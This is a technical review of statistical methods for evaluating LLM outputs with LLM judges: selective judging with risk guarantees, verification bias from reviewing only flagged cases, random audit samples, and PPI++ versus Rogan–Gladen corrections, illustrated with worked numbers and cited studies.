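Since raw confidence is unreliable, Jung and colleagues use human labels to decide how confident the judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. Their selective evaluator gives the judge's verdict on a case if the judge's confidence is at least a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains. The user sets a risk target α, which is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people among the retained cases (those on which the evaluator does not abstain). The user also sets an error level δ, which is the acceptable probability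 that the procedure will pick a threshold that misses this target.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a calibration set at random from the kind of cases the judge will grade, and collect human labels for it. If a case has several labels, use the majority.
2. Run the judge on these cases and record each verdict and its confidence.
3. Start with a strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the retained cases, n, and the disagreements with people among them, k.
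4. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate (see below).
5. If the limit is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat steps 3 and 4. Stop at the first threshold that fails and use the last one that passed.

The upper limit allows for luck in the calibration set. If the true disagreement rate is R, the number of disagreements among n retained cases follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The upper limit is the largest R for which

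P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

If the rate were any higher, the probability of a result as good as the observed one would be below δ. The calculation is exact and requires no assumption about how the judge produces its confidence.

A search through hundreds of thresholds for the best result would find some that passed by luck. The procedure avoids this by fixing the order of testing in advance and stopping at the first failure. It can therefore end on a bad threshold only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

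Theorem 1 states the resulting guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set,

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ chosen threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

The theorem holds even if the judge is inaccurate. A poor judge, or a good judge with an uninformative signal, will abstain more often, possibly on every case.

### A worked threshold

Suppose the risk target is 10% and the required confidence is 90%, so α and δ are both 0.10. At some threshold, the judge retains 300 calibration cases and disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 6.7% and its upper limit is 8.9%, which is below the target, so the threshold passes.

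With 24 disagreements in a sample of 300, the observed rate is 8.0%, below the 10% target, but the upper limit is 10.4%, so the threshold fails. If the true rate were exactly 10%, a sample of this size would contain 24 or fewer disagreements about 14% of the time, which is more often than the chosen error level. It would contain 20 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The threshold passes with at most 22 disagreements, where the upper limit is 9.7%, because 23 raise the limit to 10.02%.

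A strict threshold can fail because it retains too few calibration cases. With these settings, a threshold that retains 21 cases cannot pass even if the judge agrees with people on all of them, so the sequence has to start at a threshold that retains at least 22.

### How well the method worked

Jung and colleagues tested the method with three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, graded each case first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. The researchers calibrated a separate threshold for each judge on the cases that the earlier judges had declined. To keep the total error level at 10%, they set each judge's error level at a third of that.

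They used the ChatArena dataset and TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts. For each dataset, they drew 500 calibration cases at random, used them to set the thresholds, and measured agreement on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times.

| Method | TL;DR, 90% target: coverage | TL;DR: runs that met the target | ChatArena, 85% target: coverage | ChatArena: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
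| GPT-4, raw confidence as threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted without a margin for luck | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the exact upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade met its target in about 91% of runs, as the theory predicts for a 10% error level. Human labels alone are not enough to achieve this. In the middle row, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which observed disagreement was under the target, with no allowance for chance, and missed the target about half the time. Coverage was only slightly lower with this allowance, although the cascade also had two more judges to draw on.

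An evaluator normally calibrates once, not 1,000 times, and can't tell whether that calibration is among the 9% that fail. A smaller δ makes failure less likely but lowers coverage.

The cascade also saved money, because GPT-4 did only 17.5% of the grading on ChatArena. With a lower target of 80%, a cascade without GPT-4 covered 68.3% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs. It cost 12.6% as much as grading everything with GPT-4.

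Both datasets offered only a choice between two answers, which makes agreement easier. A third, Auto-J, also allows ties. There GPT-4 agreed with people on only 63.2% of all cases, and the cascade covered 42.6% of them at a target of 80% agreement.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the retained cases as a group. A judge can meet a 90% target by being right on 98% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, provided enough of the retained cases are easy. It can also meet the target while favouring one of the models under evaluation. Because the retained cases tend to be easier, a score calculated from them alone may not represent the full set.

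The target is agreement with people, whether or not they are right. On TL;DR, the judge had to match the majority of several annotators. ChatArena had only one human label per case, so there the judge had to match one person's preference.

The theorem also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Evaluators often break this assumption, because they calibrate a judge on the outputs of existing models and then use it to grade new ones. Jung and colleagues tested this situation on ChatArena by calibrating the judges on answers from some models and testing them on answers from other models.

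| Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The cascade still met every target in more than 90% of runs. Coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%, from 63.2% when the same models appeared in both parts. This is encouraging, but both parts came from the same dataset, with similar users and questions. The test is weaker evidence of how the cascade would perform on a new task, or on a model much stronger than any in the calibration set.

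The table also shows that raising the agreement target from 80% to 90% halves the disagreement rate allowed among retained cases but increases the share of undecided cases from 28% to 68%.

### Selective judging since 2024

The judge models that Jung and colleagues tested are now old. Later studies have changed the confidence signal, the calibration rule and the tasks, but they too have mostly used small or medium-sized open models instead of the strongest judges of 2026.

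*SCOPE* combines the signal averaged over both orders with a less strict calibration rule. A threshold passes if

disagreements − α × retained cases ≤ −1.

With 300 retained cases and a 10% target, the looser rule allows 29 disagreements, while the exact upper limit allows 22. The looser rule usually gives more coverage, but its guarantee is weaker because it controls the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets. Badshah and colleagues found average error rates of 9.7–9.9% in 1,000 random splits, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. An evaluator who will calibrate only once has good reason to prefer the stricter rule.

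Coverage still depended heavily on the judge and the task. At the 10% target, Qwen2.5-7B could decide 24.6% of MT-Bench cases and Llama-3.1-70B could decide 54.3%. On RewardBench, where all four judges were more accurate, coverage ranged from 59.4% to 98.3%.

Choosing the best of many answers is harder than choosing between two. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that as the number of answers rose from 5 to 20, higher confidence from the judge became a less consistent sign that it agreed with people. Their method first uses a calibration set to find how long a shortlist must be to contain people's favourite at least 90% of the time. It then picks one answer from the shortlist if the judge prefers it by a large enough margin, and otherwise abstains.

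The paper reports that, with ten answers and a target of 81% agreement, the two-stage method met the target in more than 90% of runs, while one-stage methods met it in only about 48–79%. These success rates are hard to accept as they stand. For one judge on TL;DR, the one-stage method's agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, yet the paper reports that it exceeded 81% in 53.8% of runs. With that average and spread, fewer than a third of runs could have exceeded 81%.

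The explanation is also incomplete, because Jung and colleagues' stopping rule remains valid even if disagreement does not rise steadily as the threshold falls. An erratic signal should make the procedure stop early and cover fewer cases, but the procedure should still meet its target. The study is stronger evidence that confidence becomes less informative when there are many answers than that the original guarantee fails.

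Some doubtful cases need more information instead of a human reviewer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had judges check factual answers without a reference answer. If a judge's confidence was too low, the system searched the web with the original question, added the top three results to the prompt and asked the judge again. It then used a second threshold to decide whether to accept the new verdict.

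The search often made a large difference. With a 20% error target on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's coverage from 7% to 82% when the judge graded answers from another copy of Qwen3-8B, but only from 22% to 47% when the judge graded answers from the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Stricter targets left few cases for the judges to decide. At a 5% target, no judge covered more than 21% of the cases in any of the four datasets, and none covered more than 1% on NQ-Open.

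This guarantee calls for caution for two reasons. In the main results, the correct verdicts came from another LLM that compared each answer with a reference answer, so the results do not measure agreement with people. The formal proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the procedure searches many pairs and picks the one with the highest coverage. The paper also reports a more conservative version that corrects for this search. In the main results, the average observed error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, model and dataset.

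### The cases a judge leaves undecided

None of these methods includes the human stage of a hybrid pipeline. Jung and colleagues' cascade abstains when its last judge is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* marks such cases for human review, but according to a footnote, the researchers excluded them instead of having people review them. If people did review these cases, the guarantee would not cover their verdicts.

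People also find these cases harder. Jung and colleagues collected judgements from three to five annotators on each of 600 ChatArena examples. With a 90% target, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on the cases the judges decided, compared with 81.5% on those they left undecided, a statistically significant difference. The two sets of cases did not differ significantly in the relative length of the two answers or in how much wording the answers shared, so the judges were probably not abstaining because of these superficial features.

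This is good evidence that the signal detects real ambiguity, but it also means that one person's verdict is least dependable on the flagged cases. The 0.815 figure makes agreement look stronger than it is. Three to five annotators voting at random would still produce an average majority share of about 0.69 to 0.75, because the larger side always has at least half the votes.

Human review can therefore lower the combined results' agreement with the human majority. Suppose a judge decides 60% of cases and matches the majority on 90% of them, while one person reviews each of the other 40% and matches the majority on 81.5%. The combined verdicts then match the majority on 86.6% of all cases. This figure is slightly too high, because the 81.5% counts each annotator's own vote towards the majority. To reach 90% overall, the pipeline would need either several reviewers for each undecided case or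 a stricter target for the judge, which would send more cases to people.

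## What is missed when humans review only the flagged cases?

People who review only the flagged cases can clear false alarms, but they miss every failure that the judge passed, so the published failure rate is usually too low. Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. The remedy is to have people also grade a random sample of unflagged cases, although a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

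### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors often confirm a screening result with a more reliable test, such as a biopsy. Because biopsies are invasive and costly, doctors perform them mainly on patients who screen positive. If researchers then evaluate the screening test using only the biopsied patients, their estimates of its accuracy are subject to verification bias, because the screening result influenced who had a biopsy.

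Begg and Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* with an imaginary screening programme for 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

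Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 biopsies after normal scans represent 400 patients, so the 5 cancers they found represent about 50. Similarly, the 50 cancers found after abnormal scans represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. Specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

Real studies show gaps of similar size. *Verification bias*, an entry in the online reference Catalog of Bias, cites a meta-analysis of stool tests for bowel cancer in which pooled sensitivity was 0.70 in studies with verification bias and 0.36 in studies without it. Other differences between the studies may explain part of this gap. Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976–1980, 26% of which had unrecognized verification bias.

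The correction works only if some patients with normal scans have a biopsy. In a hybrid pipeline where people review only flagged cases, no one checks the unflagged ones, which are the equivalent of normal scans, so there is no data for the correction to use.

### What reviewers learn from 600 flagged responses

In the earlier hypothetical example, the judge flags 600 of 10,000 responses. Suppose people review all 600 and make no mistakes. They confirm 300 failures, and the evaluator publishes a failure rate of 3%. The true rate is 5%, because another 200 failures remain among the 9,400 unflagged responses.

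The judge's own accuracy looks very different in the reviewed cases:

| Measure | Reviewed cases only | All 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 60% |
| Specificity | 0% | 96.8% |
| Agreement with people | 50% | 95% |
| Share of flags that are real failures | 50% | 50% |

Because the reviewed pile contains only responses that the judge flagged, it has no missed failures, which makes sensitivity 100%, and no correctly passed responses, which makes specificity 0%. Only the figure in the last row is right. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain that this kind of figure stays unbiased as long as the test result alone determines who receives the reference test.

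Human review makes the total less accurate in this example. Without review, the published figure would have been the judge's 6%, which is one point too high. With review, it is two points too low, because the false alarms had been offsetting the missed failures and the reviewers removed only the false alarms. Even perfect review of the flagged cases makes the total less accurate whenever there are some false alarms, but fewer than twice the number of missed failures.

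If the reviewers make no mistakes, the published rate equals the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the true failure rate. This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail 5% of the time, but the judge catches 60% of one model's failures and only 40% of the other's. The published rates are 3% and 2%, so the model whose failures are harder for the judge to detect looks safer. Whoever runs the evaluation could also lower the published rate by switching to a judge that misses more failures.

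The 3% figure is still a valid lower limit. Some judges miss so few failures that this limit is close to the true figure, though others miss far more. The sycophancy judge tested by Bhattacharjee and colleagues missed none of the failures that the human majority found, so reviewing only its flags would have corrected all of its errors on that test.

### Failures that judges pass

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) measures how well LLMs find doubtful labels in grammar benchmarks. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label marking one as acceptable. Native speakers sometimes disagree with the label, and benchmark builders want a cheap way to find such pairs.

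The study used 348 English sentence pairs from the BLiMP benchmark, each judged by about 20 crowd workers. On 19 pairs (5.5%), no more than half the workers chose the sentence labelled acceptable. Three LLMs (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) also judged which sentence in each pair was more natural. A pair counted as flagged if an LLM's choice contradicted the label. Tang and Qu compared the LLMs with individual workers and small panels, using the remaining workers as the reference standard.

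| Who checks the labels | Agreement with the remaining workers' majority | Share of unsupported labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Each of three LLMs | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| Majority of the three LLMs | 94.9% | 11% |

A checker that approved every label would do about as well as the LLMs on agreement (94.5%). A majority of the three LLMs flagged about six pairs (1.7%). People who reviewed only those six would find about two of the 19 unsupported labels.

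A single person found more of the unsupported labels, but only 16% of the pairs that one person flagged had them.

The English result rests on 19 pairs, and the gap was much smaller on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where the LLMs flagged 38–46% of the 112 unsupported labels and one person flagged 50%. An unsupported label is also not necessarily wrong. In one French pair, the sentences differ only in whether the subject "la majorité des amis de Pierre" (most of Pierre's friends) takes a plural or singular verb. The judges split evenly, plausibly because people use both forms.

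Different instructions can cause more failures to be flagged. When Gemini rated each French sentence separately instead of choosing between two, it flagged 426 pairs, including 85 of the 112 with unsupported labels. The other 27 were among the 1,267 unflagged pairs. Reviewers checking only the flagged pairs would have found about three-quarters of the unsupported labels, but they would have had to read a quarter of the dataset.

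Tang and Qu also show why people should check Gemini's flags before acting on them. Among pairs whose labels people supported, ten open language models scored 18.9 points lower on those Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting every flagged pair without review raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them. This would protect hard, valid pairs but miss the bad labels that Gemini accepted.

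### Errors that no judge notices

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a large group of judges all miss the same error. In the study, 14 LLMs checked LLM-written feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled every comment written by six of the models as valid or invalid, and about 7.5% were invalid. Some of the invalid comments suggested incorrect changes, and others referred to code that did not exist.

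Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid comments, the lowest share of any judge.

All 14 judges missed the same 26% of invalid comments (a figure caption in the paper gives about 29%), so no rule based on disagreement between these judges could send those comments to a person.

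Catching the other 74% would also require much more human reading, because an evaluator would have to flag every comment that even one judge objected to. The 14 judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of the valid comments, so people might have to read as much as 44% of all the feedback. This is an upper estimate because some of the judges' verdicts were missing.

Less demanding rules catch far fewer invalid comments. A majority vote caught 19.2% of them. Rejecting a comment when at least four judges objected caught 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of valid comments. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

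These results come from one task and from models released no later than 2025, so newer judges may do better. However, the more recent judges in Tang and Qu's study also accepted most of the labels that people rejected on the English pairs.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Selective review can also mislead when the automated grader is an ordinary program. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model solves a problem only if its code passes every automated test for that problem. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with serious faults.

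OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose these because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

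In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and the remaining 7 had various faults.

The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. It does not show that 59.4% of the whole set is faulty, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests make models fail. The engineers did not review the other 362 problems in this audit, so some of those may be faulty too.

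A model can solve a problem even when the problem is flawed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. It treats this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had seen information about the problems or their solutions during training. If OpenAI had selected only problems that GPT-5.2 failed, it could have missed these tasks.

The selection also makes reviewers more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept incorrect ones, because failures attract review and passes do not. Removing only the 82 faulty problems could therefore make a model look better than it is. A model that solved 400 of the 500 problems, none of them among the 82, would rise from 80% to 95.7% without anyone having checked whether its 400 passing solutions were correct. OpenAI instead stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, citing both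 contamination and the faulty tests.

### Audit samples

An evaluator takes an audit sample by drawing unflagged cases at random and having people grade them. In medicine, Catalog of Bias similarly recommends giving the reference test to a random sample of participants.

The main difficulty is that failures in the unflagged pile are usually rare. In the example, 200 of the 9,400 unflagged responses fail, or 2.1%. The probability that a sample of 50 contains none of them is about

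(1 − 0.0213)^50 = 34%.

A sample of 150 unflagged responses would contain no missed failures about 4% of the time. So an evaluator who checks only 50 and finds nothing wrong has little reason to think the judge catches everything.

The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the failure rate could be when people find no failures in a random sample. For a sample of n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This limit is the failure rate p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

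*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which no one had a suspected side effect.

If people grade 50 unflagged responses and find no failures, up to 6% of the unflagged responses, or 564, could still fail, and the overall failure rate could be as high as 8.6%. If they grade 150 and find none, these limits fall to 2%, 188 responses and 4.9%. The 4.9% limit would be slightly too low, since the true rate here is 5%, but a sample of 150 with no failures is unlikely. To show that no more than 0.1% of the unflagged responses fail, people would have to grade about 3,000 and find no failures.

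When the sample does contain failures, the evaluator can combine the two piles:

estimated failure rate = (failures confirmed among flagged cases + unflagged cases × share of audited cases that fail) ÷ all cases.

Suppose people audit 150 unflagged cases and find 3 failures. At that 2% rate, there would be about 188 failures among all the unflagged cases. Adding the 300 confirmed failures gives 488 out of 10,000, or 4.9%. This is close to the true rate of 5%, but the estimate is uncertain. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among unflagged cases runs from 0.41% to 5.73%. The overall failure rate could therefore be between 3.4% and 8.4%, and the judge's sensitivity between 36% and 89%.

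Finding exactly three failures is also partly luck. The table shows what an audit of 150 could find in this example.

| Failures found in the audit | Probability | Estimated overall failure rate | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 13% | 3.6% | 83% |
| 2 | 21% | 4.3% | 71% |
| 3 | 22% | 4.9% | 61% |
| 4 | 18% | 5.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 11% | 6.1% | 49% |
| 6 or more | 10% | 6.8% or more | 44% or less |

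Cronin and Vickers warn about the same instability in medical research. They cite a study of a test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Among the patients who tested negative, none of those who then had the reference examination had the disease. Finding the disease in just one of them would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUROC of 0.750. When about 10% of the participants had the reference test, most of them people with high screening scores, the corrected AUROC was about right on average, but it ranged from 0.577 to 0.860 in the middle 95% of simulations. The confidence intervals were too narrow and included the true value only 77% of the time. The number of missed cases in the sample mattered more than the total number of people tested.

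For the same reason, reviewing all 600 flagged responses is an inefficient way to estimate the total. The review and the audit together cover 750 responses and give an estimate with a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 1.1 percentage points. Grading 750 responses chosen at random from all 10,000 would have reduced that to about 0.8 points. Failures are easiest to find and fix among the flagged responses, but most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the unflagged ones.

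### Ways an audit can go wrong

The calculation fails if reviewers choose which unflagged cases to check. De Groot and colleagues point out that Begg and Greenes' correction assumes that, among patients with the same screening result, chance alone determines who receives the reference test. Suppose 400 of the 9,400 unflagged responses have low confidence scores and include 100 of the 200 missed failures. Reviewers who audit only low-confidence responses will find that about 25% fail. Applying that rate to all unflagged responses would give an overall failure rate of 26.5%, more than five times the true rate.

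Evaluators can safely check a larger share of the suspicious cases if they treat them as a separate group. They would take one random sample from the 400 low-confidence responses and another from the other 9,000, estimate the number of failures in each group, and add the two estimates.

Using a second LLM to grade the audit sample would save labour, but the flagged and unflagged cases would then have different reference standards. Medical researchers call this differential verification. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether a simple movement test could rule out elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to have an X-ray, and those who tested negative were supposed to get a follow-up phone call, but 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the results, the probability that a patient who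 tested negative had no fracture fell below the 97% that the test was meant to achieve. If the second LLM misses the same failures as the judge, the audit will not reveal them.

Researchers can also use a statistical model to try to infer the quality of cases that no one reviewed. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2026) starts with comparisons for which the human preference is known. It represents each comparison as a direction in a mathematical space, pointing from the worse answer to the better one. If a judge's verdict on an unreviewed comparison points in a very different direction from the human preferences, the method reverses the verdict. The paper reports that this improves agreement with people.

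However, its theoretical guarantee assumes that the improvements people prefer point in similar directions and that the judge's errors point in other directions. An error that looks like a good verdict breaks this assumption. A random audit doesn't require any assumption about what the errors look like, but its reviewers must be able to recognize them.

### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have an established version of the audit sample, called an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, they may have to find the relevant documents among millions of emails and files. Software predicts which documents are relevant, lawyers read those, and the rest go into a discard pile. Lawyers then read a random sample of the discard pile to estimate what share of the pile is relevant. This share is called elusion, and it is 2.1% in the example of 10,000 responses.

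Yang and colleagues ran a similar test by checking 120 excluded papers. Three of the exclusions (2.5%) were disputed, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 7.1%.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when the discard pile is large. Suppose software selects 20,000 of a million documents, and 10,000 of those are relevant. If 1% of the other 980,000 are also relevant, the search has missed 9,800 documents, nearly half of the total. Evaluators should convert the elusion rate into an estimated number of missed failures and compare that with the number found. In the judge example, an elusion rate of 2.1% means that the judge missed 40% of all failures.

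Lawyers can also use the test to decide whether to stop searching. They set a pass mark in advance, for example that a sample of 150 must contain no relevant documents. A discard pile with 2.1% elusion would fail this test about 96% of the time, and the lawyers would then have to improve the search or read more of the pile. Drawing new samples from the same pile until one passes would defeat the purpose, because the pile would have about an 18% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

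## How many human labels does a trustworthy estimate need?

Human labels on a few hundred randomly chosen cases are usually enough to estimate a failure rate to within a few percentage points. An accurate judge can cut that number to well under a hundred. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Estimating the rate of rare failures, or reporting results separately for many groups, can require thousands of labels.

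### If people graded everything

Without a judge, the number of labels depends on the failure rate and the margin of error. If people grade n responses chosen at random and the true failure rate is θ, the standard error of the rate they observe is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, so

n = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) ÷ margin².

People must grade 203 responses to estimate a failure rate of about 5% to within 3 percentage points. Estimating it to within 1 point takes 1,825, because a margin a third as wide requires nine times as many labels. Rates near 50% need the most labels. When two chatbots are evenly matched, estimating how often people prefer one to the other to within 3 points takes 1,068 labels.

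The evaluator has to guess θ in advance, perhaps from a small pilot. The total number of responses matters little unless people grade a large share of them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a large set of machine scores with a small set of cases that both the judge and people have graded. The judge's average over the large set is precise but biased, and the small set provides an estimate of the bias to subtract:

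PPI estimate = judge's average on the large set − (judge's average on the small set − people's average on the small set).

In the earlier hypothetical example, the judge flags 6% of 10,000 responses when 5% truly fail. Suppose people grade another 200 responses from the same source. Among these, the judge flags 14 (7%) and people find 11 failures (5.5%). The judge's estimated bias is 1.5 percentage points, so the PPI estimate is 6% − 1.5% = 4.5%.

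This estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is. The first term is, on average, the true rate plus the judge's bias, and the bracket is, on average, the bias alone. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. As Dorner and colleagues set out, the two terms come from separate cases, so their variances add:

variance = Var(judge's score) ÷ N + Var(judge's score − human score) ÷ n,

where N is the number of cases in the large set and n the number in the small one. With 10,000 machine scores the first term almost vanishes. In the second term, the difference is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the bias. For this judge that is 0.05 − 0.01² = 0.0499. The variance of the human scores alone is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Plain PPI is therefore slightly less precise than ignoring the judge, even though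 the judge is right on 95% of cases.

A tuned version called PPI++ solves this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = people's average on the small set + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The best weight is the covariance of the judge's and people's scores, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's scores. Here it is about 0.47, so the estimate is 5.5% + 0.47 × (6% − 7%) = 5.0%. The judge flagged 7% of the small set but only 6% of the large one, which suggests that people's 5.5% was a little high, so the correction lowers it.

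With the best weight,

variance = (θ(1 − θ) ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² ÷ (1 + n/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. This can never exceed the variance of the human labels alone. The saving depends on ρ², which for this judge is only 0.27.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is, uses the judge's error rates. It reverses the equation that relates the measured failure rate to the true one:

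true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The judge in the example has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96.84%, so the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.0316) ÷ 0.5684 = 5%.

The divisor is Youden's J, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the numerator. At a J of 0.57 errors grow by a factor of 1.8, at 0.2 by a factor of 5, and at zero the formula has no answer. The sensitivity is also hard to estimate, because only about 10 of 200 random labels will be failures. These are the standard errors in the example, using large-sample formulas:

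| Method, with 200 human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.54 points |
| Plain PPI | 1.60 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1.32 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.56 points |

The order of the last three holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for pass-or-fail scores and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. Rogan–Gladen is less precise than even plain PPI unless the judge is perfect.

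They also tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers, and a random 10% of the votes served as the labelled set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate averaged 0.27–0.30 in width with PPI++ and 0.76–0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are nearly useless because they cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

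Using the judges probably didn't reduce the number of human labels needed in this test. The labelled sets held only about 41 to 49 votes, and a simple interval from that many votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so their verdicts only weakly predicted which answer people would prefer.

### When Rogan–Gladen is worth using

With Rogan–Gladen, an evaluator can measure sensitivity and specificity on one model's answers and apply them to the next model without new human labels, because they describe the judge. PPI++ needs labelled answers from each model. Rogan–Gladen also works with a labelled set that deliberately contains many failures, provided they resemble the failures that occur in use.

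Reuse is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where the rates differed, a comparison of Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected judge put it 13 points behind, so the correction made the error worse. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

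On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, and the difference in J between them could have been due to chance. Rogan–Gladen still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no clear difference in the judge's error rates therefore gives little protection when two models are close. Checking for a difference also requires labelled answers from both models, which reduces the saving. PPI++ is the better default, and Rogan–Gladen is worth considering only when J is high and labelled answers from several models show that J is stable.

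### Kim's design formula

An evaluator can also use the variance formula to plan a study. Kim starts with n\*, the number of human labels that would give the desired precision if people worked alone. The judge grades N cases and people grade n of them, chosen at random. Setting the variance equal to the target gives

σ²/n\* ≈ (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − ρ²)],

where σ² is the variance of the human scores and π = n/N is the share of cases that people grade. The first term in the bracket is the uncertainty that would remain if people graded all N cases. The second is the penalty for using the judge on the others. Solving for n gives

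n = N(1 − ρ²) ÷ (N/n\* − ρ²).

Kim's main example aims for the precision that 200 human labels would give on their own. It uses an R² of 0.7, which is the estimate of ρ² from earlier data. With 2,000 machine scores, n = 2,000 × 0.3 ÷ (10 − 0.7) = 64.5, so people must grade 65 cases.

| Machine scores | Human labels for a precision worth 200 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 61 |
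| Unlimited | 60 |

The estimate needs at least n\*(1 − ρ²) human labels, which is 60 here, however many cases the judge grades. Past a few thousand machine scores, saving more labels requires a better judge.

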